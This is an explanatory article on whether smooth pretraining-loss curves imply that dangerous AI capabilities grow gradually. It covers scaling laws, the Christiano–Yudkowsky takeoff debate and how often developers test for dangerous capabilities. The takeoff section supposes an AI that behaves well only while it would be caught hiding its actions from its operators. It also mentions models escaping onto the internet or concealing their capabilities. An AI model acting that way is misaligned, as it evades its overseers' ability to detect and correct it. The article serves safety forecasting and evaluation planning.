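# Does a smooth pretraining loss curve mean that dangerous capabilities grow smoothly?

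## What the loss curve measures, and what "smooth" means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Then, in post-training, they fine-tune it and apply reinforcement learning so that it follows instructions or completes tasks. The standard measure of progress in pretraining is the pretraining loss, the model's average prediction error over a sample of text. The loss falls as developers use more computation, and it falls regularly enough that they can often forecast a large run's final loss from smaller runs.

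Some people debating how fast AI will advance take this regularity as a sign that abilities, including those that could do severe harm, will also arrive gradually. Whether that inference holds depends on what the loss averages over and on what "smooth" means, since people use the word for several different properties.

### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, one half gives 0.69 nats, and one in a hundred gives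 4.61.

Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", with one token per word and invented but plausible probabilities:

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| capital | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| France | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The six losses add up to about 12.5 nats, so the average is 2.09 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in eight for the right token. From here on, "pretraining loss" means the cross-entropy loss, which is this average taken over all the tokens in held-out text (text kept out of training).

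Half of the total comes from the word "capital", which no reader could have predicted after "The". The word "Paris", the only one that takes much knowledge of geography to predict, contributes less than 1%. The average weights both words equally.

### The power law and its floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the loss curve the form that most later work starts from:

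L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants, which researchers estimate by training many models and fitting the formula to their final losses. People often call it the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its conclusions.

The term E is the lowest possible loss, that of a predictor that knows the true probability of every continuation but not which one the writer chose. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. The term A/N^α is the extra loss that even a perfectly trained network has because its size is limited. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more parameters and more data can remove.

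Nobody observes the floor directly, so its estimated height depends on the fit. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the same formula to 240 data points read off a figure in the original paper and got noticeably different constants. They traced the difference to the original team's fitting procedure, which had stopped too early, and to the published exponents, which had been rounded too much.

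| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2085.4 | 0.366 |

For a model of Chinchilla's size, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original constants give a total loss of about 1.92 nats, of which 0.23 are reducible. The corrected constants give 1.97, of which 0.16 are reducible. The totals are close, but the corrected fit leaves almost a third less loss to remove. The constants also depend on the text and how it is split into tokens, so a loss of 1.97 on one dataset is not comparable with a loss of 1.97 on another.

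Under the corrected formula, ten times the parameters and ten times the data, or about a hundred times the computation, would lower the total loss from 1.97 to 1.89. That is a fall of less than 5%, although the reducible part shrinks by more than half. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) points out that at large enough compute budgets the irreducible part makes up essentially all of the loss, so the formula no longer distinguishes one training configuration from another.

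### How far ahead the curve can be forecast

A formula of this kind is smooth by construction because it is made of powers and sums. In experiments, separately trained models land close to it. Kaplan and colleagues established this for transformers, the standard design for language models, with networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their formulas had no floor, so each doubling of the parameter count multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, though the team noted that the curve would have to flatten eventually. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and added the floor. They also saw a slight bend in the plot of best loss against computation, so projections from very small models differed from those based on larger ones.

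The best-known forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run). Shortly after GPT-4's run began, OpenAI used this fit to predict the model's final loss, without using any partial results. It measured loss on internal code that was not in the training set, and reports that the prediction had "high accuracy". The same report says that certain capabilities remain hard to predict.

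In 2026, Marin, a project that publishes its models and training records, ran a more open test. According to the model card for Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the team registered in advance a forecast of the final loss for the largest run in its Delphi suite, a 25-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and was off by no more than 0.2%.

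The choice of formula mattered considerably to that result. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on Delphi's seven largest runs, after fitting them to the 81 smaller ones. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by 0.018 nats on average. A plain Chinchilla formula was off by 0.149, about eight times as much and roughly the size of the whole reducible loss in the Chinchilla example above (the test text differs, so the comparison is loose). The most accurate method, which added a learned correction to the Chinchilla formula, was off by 0.005 and 0.006 nats at the two smaller budgets and by 0.032 at the largest.

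Forecast errors should grow with distance from the fitted runs. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a small error in the fitted exponent matters more the further the forecast extends beyond those runs, and that having to estimate the floor adds uncertainty. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's errors also grow with distance on the original Chinchilla data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they came from small models.

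So the loss can follow a smooth curve and still be hard to forecast. The teams at OpenAI and Marin that forecast it successfully kept the training recipe consistent across model sizes, and changing the optimizer or data can move a model onto a different curve. When the recipe is consistent, the regularity of the total loss is about as well supported as anything in the field, and the argument about dangerous capabilities does not depend on disputing it.

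### Three horizontal axes

People who talk about "the loss curve" may mean a plot of the loss against any of three quantities.

Training steps within a single run are the finest-grained of these axes. In each step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of text and slightly adjusts all the parameters to lower it. The 6.7-billion-parameter Delphi model took 53,131 steps, each on roughly 131,000 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues have a separate formula for this axis, in which the reducible loss falls as a power of the number of steps after an early transient. The raw measurements vary from batch to batch, and Hoffmann and colleagues averaged over neighbouring steps before using them. Developers can save the model at any step, and as often as their storage allows.

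The formula with N and D describes scale across models, so each point on its curve is a separate, finished model. This curve differs from the loss curve of one long run because developers usually reduce the size of the updates on a schedule during training. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model whose schedule was meant to end there. They attributed part of Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken advice on model size to treating the two as equivalent. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses training steps, amount of data and model size as separate axes.

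A plot of loss against scale has many points at small scales and very few at large ones. Delphi has 81 runs up to 3 × 10^20 operations but only three larger budgets, each ten times the one before. Hoffmann and colleagues remark that developers can typically train a very large model only once. The line between two such models on a chart is an interpolation, and there may be no model in between that anyone could have tested.

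The formula does not include calendar time. Turning a curve over compute into a curve over years requires knowing how quickly budgets grow, how much methods improve, and when companies release their models. If one developer triples its compute every year and another waits and then uses thirty times as much on a single run, both move along the same scaling curve, but the public sees about three modest improvements from the first and one large improvement from the second. Post-training can also change what a model does on a given date without adding a point to the pretraining curve.

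### Continuity, slowness and jumps

A function is continuous if small enough changes in its input produce arbitrarily small changes in its output. The probability that a network assigns to any token is a continuous function of its parameters, and each training step normally changes the parameters very little, so the probability of a correct answer seldom moves far in one step. A score that counts only the model's top answer can flip from wrong to right in a single step, when the right answer becomes slightly more probable than the previous top answer, but even then the underlying probabilities have hardly changed.

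Continuity in training steps is therefore a weak property. Nearly every ability has it, including one that goes from useless to reliable during a small fraction of a run. Smoothness is reassuring only if the ability also improves slowly, over a large fraction of the run.

A standard S-shaped curve makes the difference exact. Wang and colleagues use one to describe how the loss on a single token falls during training. Applied here, purely as an illustration, to the success rate on some task, it reads

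s(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(a − τ)))

where a is the position along the chosen axis, τ is the midpoint of the rise, and λ sets how steep it is. The curve is continuous, and indeed infinitely differentiable, for every finite λ. The distance over which the success rate climbs from 10% to 90% is about 4.4/λ. Doubling λ halves that distance and leaves the curve exactly as smooth in the mathematical sense.

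Whether an ability seems to appear gradually or suddenly depends on how long the climb takes compared with the gap between evaluations. Suppose the success rate takes 2,000 steps of a 50,000-step run to rise from 10% to 90%. A team that tests the model every 500 steps will see about four intermediate results, while a team that tests every 5,000 steps will probably see failure in one test and success in the next.

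The same comparison applies to scale, though developers have less freedom to add measurements. Suppose that the climb takes a threefold increase in compute, and that each of a developer's models uses ten times the compute of the one before. If the climb is equally likely to begin at any point between two models on a logarithmic scale, the chance that some model lands inside it is a little under one half. Otherwise, the developer goes from a model that nearly always fails to one that nearly always succeeds, with no model in between to serve as a warning. Testing the larger model repeatedly during training would fill the gap for the developer, but not for outsiders who see only released models.

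Here, a jump is a rise from near failure to near success over an interval no longer than the gap between two evaluations or two model generations. The rise need not be mathematically discontinuous, and whether it counts as a jump depends on the observer. The team that trains a model can see an ability improve gradually, while a regulator who receives only the finished model sees it jump. The literature on "emergent abilities" is mostly about jumps that occur as scale increases.

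A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if somebody misused it or an AI system used it without authorization. The usual examples are advanced cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. The practical question is whether the rise in such an ability spans enough of the axis along which people test for somebody to notice and act before the rise is complete. They may have to act early, because if a model succeeds at a break-in only one time in ten, an attacker who can make twenty independent attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

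## The argument from smooth loss in the debate over AI takeoff

Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. They disagree about how long that period will last and how much warning there will be. Gradualists, who expect steady change with visible intermediate stages, have mostly argued from economics and the history of technology. The smooth loss curve became part of the dispute in 2021, as extra support for their view.

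### The gradualist case before loss curves

*Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is the best-known statement of the gradualist view. Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the later debate. If Christiano is right, governments and companies will have several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme stage begins. The same summary reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

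He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an extremely capable one, and that the slightly worse AI would already change the economy and military power almost as much. Gradualists also cite historical cases. British output grew along a fairly smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution, and chess programs, ships and computers all improved incrementally. None of these arguments concerns text prediction, and Kaplan and colleagues did not publish their scaling laws until two years later.

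Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded to the essay line by line in September 2021, in a chat published as *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*. He accepted that an almost-as-good system usually exists before a good one, but denied that it must have almost as large an effect. An earlier system might contain 95% of the later one's technology and have much less than 10% of its impact. For example, an almost-critical nuclear pile existed an hour before the first critical one, and its net power output was negligible. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, consisted largely of existing techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength.

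He also pointed to thresholds outside the AI itself. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would catch it misbehaving, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything. A small gain in ability could therefore bring a large change in behaviour. Feedback can also turn a small change into a large one. Yudkowsky noted that a chain reaction dies out if its multiplication factor is 0.999 but grows if it is 1.001.

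So there are two separate links, one from a system's design to its abilities and one from its abilities to their effects. Evidence about loss can bear only on the first. Even if every ability grew smoothly as the loss fell, Yudkowsky's point about thresholds in the world would still hold.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued about human evolution. Yudkowsky's example was the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which a modest change in brains led to spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. He wrote that selection changes things continuously on the measure it selects for, and can change them very quickly on other measures. AI companies select for usefulness, so usefulness should grow steadily. This reply is awkward for the argument from loss, because pretraining selects for low loss, and dangerous capabilities could change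 quickly even while loss falls smoothly.

Pretraining, however, selects for low average prediction error. By Christiano's principle, the loss should therefore change smoothly, but an ability that nobody selects for could still change quickly. The principle gives some reason to expect cyberattack ability to grow smoothly, because it shares much of the skill of programming, which companies want to improve and constantly measure. There is less reason to expect this of the ability to help with biological weapons, which no company is trying to improve.

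Gradual progress can also be fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI systems improve continuously, yet take only about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

### What GPT-3's perplexity could predict

In the comments on the published chat, Matthew Barnett posted a graph of language models' progress in perplexity on Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of English text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss in nats, so it carries the same information as the loss. (The "capital of France" example has a perplexity of about 8.) The last drop on the graph came from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Barnett called the drop a discontinuity, though not a very shocking one, because ordinary progress would have reached the same level in another year or two.

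Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had followed scaling closely, replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity. Gwern argued that GPT-3 mattered because it showed that the trend continued when many experts had expected it to stop, and because it brought abilities that nobody had forecast. In the reply, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* quotes at length, Gwern gave an example in bits per character, another unit for the same kind of loss. The scores alone don't explain why a model at 0.80 should be useful when a model at 0.90 is largely useless.

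Gwern then listed questions that a forecaster with a perplexity graph could not answer. At what loss could a model break into computers and escape onto the internet? At what size would models start to learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt? How much economic value would come from lowering the loss by another hundredth of a bit? The forecaster could use the graph to predict only the loss. In Gwern's view, the only point on the graph with a known meaning was where models predict text as well as humans do, and by then the forecast would be too late to help.

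Gwern also suggested how total loss could fall smoothly while individual abilities jump. The total might be an average of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped curves, whose separate plateaus and breakthroughs cancel out. Gwern gave no derivation for this conjecture, but researchers have since worked on its mathematics.

Little evidence was available in 2021. Another commenter described preliminary results from BIG-bench, a collaborative collection of about 200 language tasks. Between ten million and ten billion parameters, the average score had grown roughly with the logarithm of model size. Above ten billion it grew much faster, and scores on some tasks went from nearly zero to nearly human level. Someone replied that scores that run from 0 to 1 tend to rise faster as they approach the middle, and that contributors had probably submitted tasks that existing models failed. Tasks chosen that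 way would show acceleration even if a random sample of tasks did not.

Gwern then asked whether anyone had predicted in 2018 what models of GPT-3's size would be able to do. Barnett knew of nobody, but replied that this was a different and much more specific question than whether language models would reach roughly GPT-3's measured performance. Barnett's claim that the measured performance was predictable is compatible with Gwern's claim that the abilities were not.

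Yudkowsky took Gwern's side and called the gradualist argument a "shell game". He wrote that surface abilities do "weird jumpy things", and then someone finds an underlying trend that stayed smooth and tells the audience to expect gradual progress on the surface too. He agreed that the smooth trend could have predicted the jumps for anyone who had watched the same history on other planets and knew where on the line each ability appeared. In his view, forecasters lack that knowledge and cannot get it from the trend alone.

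Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any benchmark in use, and said Yudkowsky should propose better measures if those were the wrong ones. Another participant objected that Gwern had attacked a straw man, because forecasters usually extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, for example, extends GPT-3's benchmark results to larger models, and warns that such extrapolations become much less reliable the further they go.

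One commenter expected few abilities to have a strongly non-linear relationship with perplexity, but granted that arithmetic might be an exception. They also noted that Google's chatbot researchers had found a nearly linear relationship between perplexity and human ratings of how sensible and specific the replies were.

These answers address the charge of bad faith, because people who forecast revenue and benchmark scores are not relying on the loss alone. But they also make the forecast depend more on task scores, and for the most severe abilities there was no series of scores to extend. One commenter in the thread expected that by 2050 language models could do significant security analysis of the code that existed in 2020. He thought the change would look in retrospect like somebody flicking a switch, but he could not say when in those thirty years it would happen, and Barnett's perplexity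 graph did not narrow the range.

The thread came closest to the question of danger in a discussion of revenue. One participant observed that income from models like GPT-3 had stayed at zero for years and then risen, and that the perplexity trend could not be used to predict when this would happen. Barnett replied that every product goes from no revenue to some revenue. That first step seldom matters in itself for an ordinary product, since the first sale is small, but it might for a model that can carry out a serious attack without help, because the first success could do most of the harm.

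### Bets and tests

Barnett said that if surface abilities jump, Yudkowsky should name one that will jump well before the end, say how to measure it, and propose a bet. Christiano had been asking for the same thing throughout, and said he would bet on almost anything.

A bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano proved hard to arrange. Yudkowsky said he could rarely find an event to which he gave 75% and Christiano 25%. He thinks nobody knows where abilities lie along the trend, so he gives each of many possible surprises a low probability. His failure to name a likely jump is therefore only weak evidence that jumps are rare. It is also a weakness in his view, because a theory that makes so few confident predictions is hard to refute.

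Yudkowsky and Christiano found one disagreement, over whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano put it at less than 4%, and later raised his figure for a gold medal to 8%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had reached gold-medal level.

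One forecaster gave the event a 16% chance and the other gave it 8%, so its occurrence favours the first forecaster by a factor of about two. That is a modest shift, as Christiano had pointed out when they discussed how many such bets it would take to learn anything. The result also provides little evidence about pretraining loss, because both companies had relied heavily on reinforcement learning after pretraining. It shows that a well-informed gradualist could be surprised by the speed of progress in one domain.

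Carl Shulman, a researcher whose work had influenced Christiano's, proposed a test that does involve loss. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a conversation from the same month, he said that "huge kinks in loss graphs on automated programming/Putnam problems" would show that Yudkowsky's picture was right. (The Putnam is a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates.) The kinks would have to come from a single discovery with a much bigger impact than the transformer, not from more compute and data.

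Yudkowsky accepted this with reservations. Such kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, but his view did not require them. He did not specifically expect them within three years, and thought they would become more likely as AI approached the critical stage. He also doubted that a sharp drop in loss would require anything much bigger than the transformer.

Shulman's test looks at loss on particular kinds of problem, so it is far more sensitive than a test that looks for a kink in total loss. But it excludes gains from larger inputs, so it leaves out the case Gwern had in mind, in which a developer scales up the same method and an ability appears. It would also miss an ability whose score jumps while loss on the relevant problems falls steadily. A decade without kinks would therefore be evidence against sudden breakthroughs in method, but it would not settle whether abilities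 jump with scale.

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky also argued that graphs of steady trends are fragile and that "their meanings are even more fragile and break down earlier". He would not be terribly surprised if benchmark results stayed on their trend lines while GPT-4 somehow seemed not much smarter than GPT-3 to people talking with it. He compared this to Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. He said that people kept its graphs looking steady by changing what they plotted, but that home computers got much faster between 1990 and 2000 and hardly any faster between 2010 and 2020.

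This doubt about what the loss measures applies in both directions, since a falling loss might bring no new ability for a while, or a great deal at once. Shulman answered that human impressions of how sensible a model's replies were had tracked the benchmarks well, and that he expected this to continue. A reader of the exchange added that it would be a strange coincidence if perplexity kept falling on schedule with no gain in apparent intelligence. The text would have to contain a large supply of shallow regularities, and models would have to learn them at exactly the pace at which they had previously learned deeper ones.

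Shulman was right this time. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, most users found it much more capable than GPT-3, though it had also received post-training that the original GPT-3 lacked. Yudkowsky had thought a break was more likely somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than at the next step. He conceded that GPT-3's success was noticeable evidence for Christiano's view. But he objected to the scoring, arguing that a forecaster who bets on trends gains a little each time a trend continues and should lose much more when one breaks.

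Shulman was fairly confident that scaling laws that had held over eight or nine factors of ten would hold for about two more, but not ten more. He also pointed out that the experiments behind these laws had kept the architecture fixed.

### Smooth probabilities behind sudden scores

By 2022 the argument had moved to results on individual tasks. On some BIG-bench tasks, accuracy rose abruptly in larger models, but the log-probability they gave the correct answer (the negative of the loss on that task's answers) had already been improving smoothly in smaller models. A forum post argued that people might therefore see dangerous changes coming, and Christiano defended the idea in the comments.

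He took the smooth log-probabilities as good evidence that something inside the model was also changing smoothly, and that the abruptness was in the behaviour or in how it was scored. The point at which the score jumps would depend on details such as how success is defined, how long the answer is and how much the model's outputs vary. For example, if a task takes twenty steps and each must succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises success on the whole task from about 12% to 82%, so a moderate improvement in the individual steps appears as a jump in the final score.

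A critic in the thread thought this went too far. If one measure changes smoothly and another abruptly, that doesn't show which one reflects what happens inside the model. Induction heads, a mechanism for continuing repeated patterns, were already a counterexample. They form quickly during training but leave a nearly invisible bump in the total loss.

Christiano conceded in reply that induction made only a small blip in the total loss, because it was one small contributor, but a big jump on some subtasks. A larger model, he thought, would probably have many such events that mattered for a subtask but made no blip in the overall curve. He did not think this explained the BIG-bench results, because there the log-probabilities and the accuracy came from the same questions.

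Christiano, the leading gradualist, had thus agreed that the total loss can change smoothly even when a particular ability changes abruptly. He still defended the value of measuring the loss on the task itself, but with reservations. In some artificial problems, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones, hidden progress does not always show up in perplexity. A forecaster may then have to find another measure, and Christiano thought it unclear whether a suitable one always exists.

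He also distinguished the claim that people may be able to predict jumps from the claim that they already can, and said only an experiment could establish the second. He suggested hiding the results of large models from a forecaster, who would then try to predict them from the success criterion and the log-probabilities of smaller models. Christiano was willing to bet that this would work.

Another commenter asked what the equivalent measurement would be for a model's ability to conceal its capabilities, or to hack the firmware of the chips it runs on. Researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to the known right answer of a multiple-choice question. This is harder for a break-in because there are many possible routes, most of which nobody has written down, and a model's loss on text describing one successful attack may be a poor guide to its chance of finding another. The objection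 is consistent with task-specific loss being informative, but it implies that someone must first build suitable tasks for the abilities people fear most.

### Three strengths of the argument

People on both sides often spoke as if there were one argument from smooth loss. There are at least three, and they need very different evidence. The strongest, which can be called the bounding argument, runs as follows:

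1. The total loss falls smoothly as models grow.
2. Any ability that helps to predict text lowers the total loss.
3. A sudden large gain in such an ability would therefore produce a visible drop in the total loss.
4. Nobody observes such drops.
5. So no ability of this kind, dangerous or otherwise, improves suddenly.

No named participant defended this argument in full, and Christiano's 2022 concession contradicts its third line. It is closer to an impression a reader might take from Barnett's graph, or to the position Yudkowsky accused gradualists of slipping into. It still deserves an answer because part of it is correct. An ability that affected a large part of all text could not improve greatly and suddenly without disturbing the total loss. The bounding argument depends on how large that part must be, and "Paris" contributed less than 1% of the loss in a six-word sentence about France.

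The correlation argument is more modest:

1. The total loss falls smoothly as models grow.
2. Scores on most tasks have moved roughly in step with the loss, with few exceptions.
3. The next abilities, including dangerous ones, will probably behave like most of the earlier ones.
4. So jumps are possible but unlikely.

Barnett and the commenter who expected few non-linear relationships came closest to holding this view, and Shulman's remarks about human impressions support its second line. Gwern rejected that line, arguing that scores on individual tasks were wildly jumpy. Yudkowsky mainly disputed the third, because he expected the meaning of the graphs to change before the graphs did. The argument is inductive, so its strength depends on how common the exceptions are and whether dangerous abilities resemble them. An attack that requires many correct steps in a row looks more like arithmetic,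 which even the gradualist side accepted as an exception, than like holding a sensible conversation.

The task-specific argument gives up on the total:

1. For a well-defined task, a developer can measure the probability that a model gives to correct answers or to the individual steps.
2. This probability usually improves gradually, and starts to improve before the score does.
3. So a developer who measures it can usually see the ability coming, whatever the total loss is doing.

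Christiano held this view in 2022, and Shulman's test is based on a similar assumption, since it involves looking for kinks in the loss on programming and mathematics. Gwern's 2021 objections barely affect the argument, because they concern what one can infer from the total loss. The argument has two weak points: its second line is an empirical claim about each task, and one must have chosen the right task in advance.

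Christiano's wider case does not depend on any of the three. He could still argue that companies will sell each intermediate system, that heavy investment fills the gaps where surprises would occur, and that most technologies have improved gradually. Shulman, too, relied on data from AI Impacts, a research group that had searched the history of technology for large jumps and found few, with nuclear weapons as an extreme case. Yudkowsky's objections about thresholds and feedback apply to these arguments, but rejecting the inference from smooth loss is not in itself a reason to expect a sudden takeoff.

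### How often to test

The dispute matters in practice because developers have to decide how much a model may grow between rounds of safety tests. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both set that interval as a multiple of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods so that models with equal general performance count as equal. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September, called for tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in beta that December, called for such tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Both companies have since revised these documents.

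For a model like Chinchilla, the total loss falls by only about three hundredths of a nat over a fourfold increase, but this doesn't measure how quickly a particular ability climbs from 10% to 90% success. The table repeats the earlier calculation of the chance that at least one test falls inside such a climb, using the shorter intervals in these policies.

| Increase in compute that the climb takes | Tests at every doubling | Tests at every fourfold increase | Tests at every tenfold increase |
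|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 58% | 29% | 18% |
| 2 times | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 times | 100% | 79% | 48% |
| 4 times | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The short climbs in the upper rows do not happen if the bounding argument is right, so a fourfold interval is comfortably short. If the correlation argument is right, such climbs are rare, and the interval is a reasonable gamble whose odds depend on the task. A developer who accepts only the task-specific argument would track the log-probability of correct steps on cyberattack or biology tasks from one checkpoint to the next, and would shorten the interval when that log-probability began to rise faster.

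## What the total loss can and cannot rule out

The bounding argument depends on how much of the text an ability must affect before a sudden jump in that ability would show in the total loss. Because the total loss is an average, simple arithmetic gives this figure.

### The averaging identity

Treat an ability as a skill if it lowers the loss on an identifiable group of tokens. Its skill share, p, is the fraction of all tokens in the held-out text that belong to that group. Its per-skill loss is the average loss on those tokens alone. The total loss L is then

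L = p × (per-skill loss) + (1 − p) × (average loss on all other tokens)

This is an ordinary weighted average of two groups. It doesn't depend on how models learn, and it holds exactly for any model as long as the text stays the same. It also works for more groups, with L equal to the sum of each group's share times its loss, provided that every token belongs to exactly one group. Many tokens depend on several skills at once, so dividing a whole corpus by skill requires some arbitrary choices. Using two groups only requires deciding which tokens depend on the skill in question.

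Now suppose the model improves and its total loss falls by d. If the skill's tokens gain g nats on average and the others gain h, then

d = p × g + (1 − p) × h

If loss on the other text has not risen, h is zero or more, so p × g is at most d and the skill can have gained at most d/p nats per token. If loss on the other text has risen, the skill can have gained more. For a skill with a 1% share, a rise of 0.01 nats per token in loss on the other text allows an extra gain of about one nat per token.

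A gain of two nats multiplies the typical probability of the right token by 7.4, for example from 10% to 74%. A gain of three nats multiplies it by 20, for example from 4% to 80%. Going from near failure to near success on a single token therefore takes about three nats.

### A fourfold increase in compute

Take Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, and double both. Training compute is roughly proportional to their product, so it rises fourfold. With the rounded constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, the loss falls from 1.937 to 1.890, or by about 0.046 nats. The most that a skill can gain in this step depends on its share:

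| Skill share | Largest possible gain, in nats per token | Factor by which the typical probability can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| 2.3% | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 4,600 | no practical limit |

So a model could learn a skill worth 2 nats per token entirely within this one step if the skill's share of tokens is below about 2.3%. The threshold depends on the fit. The unrounded constants give a fall of 0.043 nats and a threshold of 2.2%, while the constants re-estimated by Besiroglu and colleagues give 0.034 nats and 1.7%. Rounding matters because, as they point out, rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 increases the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens.

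These thresholds are generous because they assume that nothing else improves. Normally, the model's predictions on the rest of the text also improve, so a jump in the skill would push the total loss below the expected curve. Whether anyone would notice this extra drop depends on how noisy the loss measurements are.

### Jumps smaller than the noise

If a skill affects 1 in 100,000 tokens and the loss on those tokens falls by 3 nats, the total loss falls by 0.00003 nats, about 1/1,500 of the fall in the example above.

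The final loss varies between training runs by much more than the effect of the rare skill. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained a 50-million-parameter model five times on 6 billion tokens, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the data. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0027 nats, or 90 times the skill's effect. Most of this variation came from the seed. The limited size of the validation set accounted for only 0.0006 nats, which is still about 20 times the skill's effect. Seed effects were up to three times larger with less suitable training settings.

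Other teams report similar or greater variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a standard deviation of 0.008 nats for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens. The ratios in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) imply that the training curves of runs differing only in their seed are on average roughly 0.011 to 0.016 nats apart. At those levels, a 3-nat jump changes the total loss by as much as the scatter only when the skill's share reaches between 0.1% and 0.5%. Someone comparing a large model with a forecast also has to allow for forecast error, which averaged 0.018 nats for the Delphi team and raises the required share to 0.6%.

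All of these models are small, and seed effects at the largest scales are mostly unknown because developers rarely train a model that large twice. Comparisons within a single run are also less noisy, because the seed is fixed and much of the sampling error cancels if the team uses the same validation text each time. Even so, someone watching only the total loss would have to distinguish a drop of 0.00003 nats from the ordinary decline and the fluctuations between steps.

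The validation set that Ajroldi and colleagues used has 838 million tokens, so a skill that affects 1 token in 100,000 would affect about 8,400 of them. An average gain of 3 nats on those tokens would be unmistakable to anyone who looked at them separately. Averaging over the whole set hides the gain, and finding it requires knowing which tokens to look at.

### What the bound does exclude

A skill that a model uses across much of the text can improve very little in a single jump. If the skill affects 20% of tokens, the loss on those tokens can fall by at most 0.23 nats in the fourfold step, which would raise the typical probability of a correct token from 50% to about 63%. A model cannot go from barely following grammar to following it well in one such step while its total loss stays on the curve.

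The same limit applies to many narrow skills combined. About 1,500 skills, each with a share of 1 in 100,000 and a gain of 3 nats, would account for the entire fall in loss that the formula predicts. If 15,000 of them jumped at once, the loss would fall ten times as far. So a smooth total loss rules out a sudden leap in most of what a model can do with ordinary text. This is the part of the bounding argument that holds, and it counts against some of the more dramatic accounts of a sudden general breakthrough in pretraining.

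*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) models each piece of text as needing a few randomly chosen skills. It assumes that a model's avoidable prediction errors show up as wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about the text. Once the model makes serious mistakes on only a small fraction of the pieces, few skills can have such mistakes in most of the text that needs them. In the example used to explain the paper's graphs, at least 80% of skills have no such mistakes in at least 84% of their text. Most skills therefore have to improve as the loss falls.

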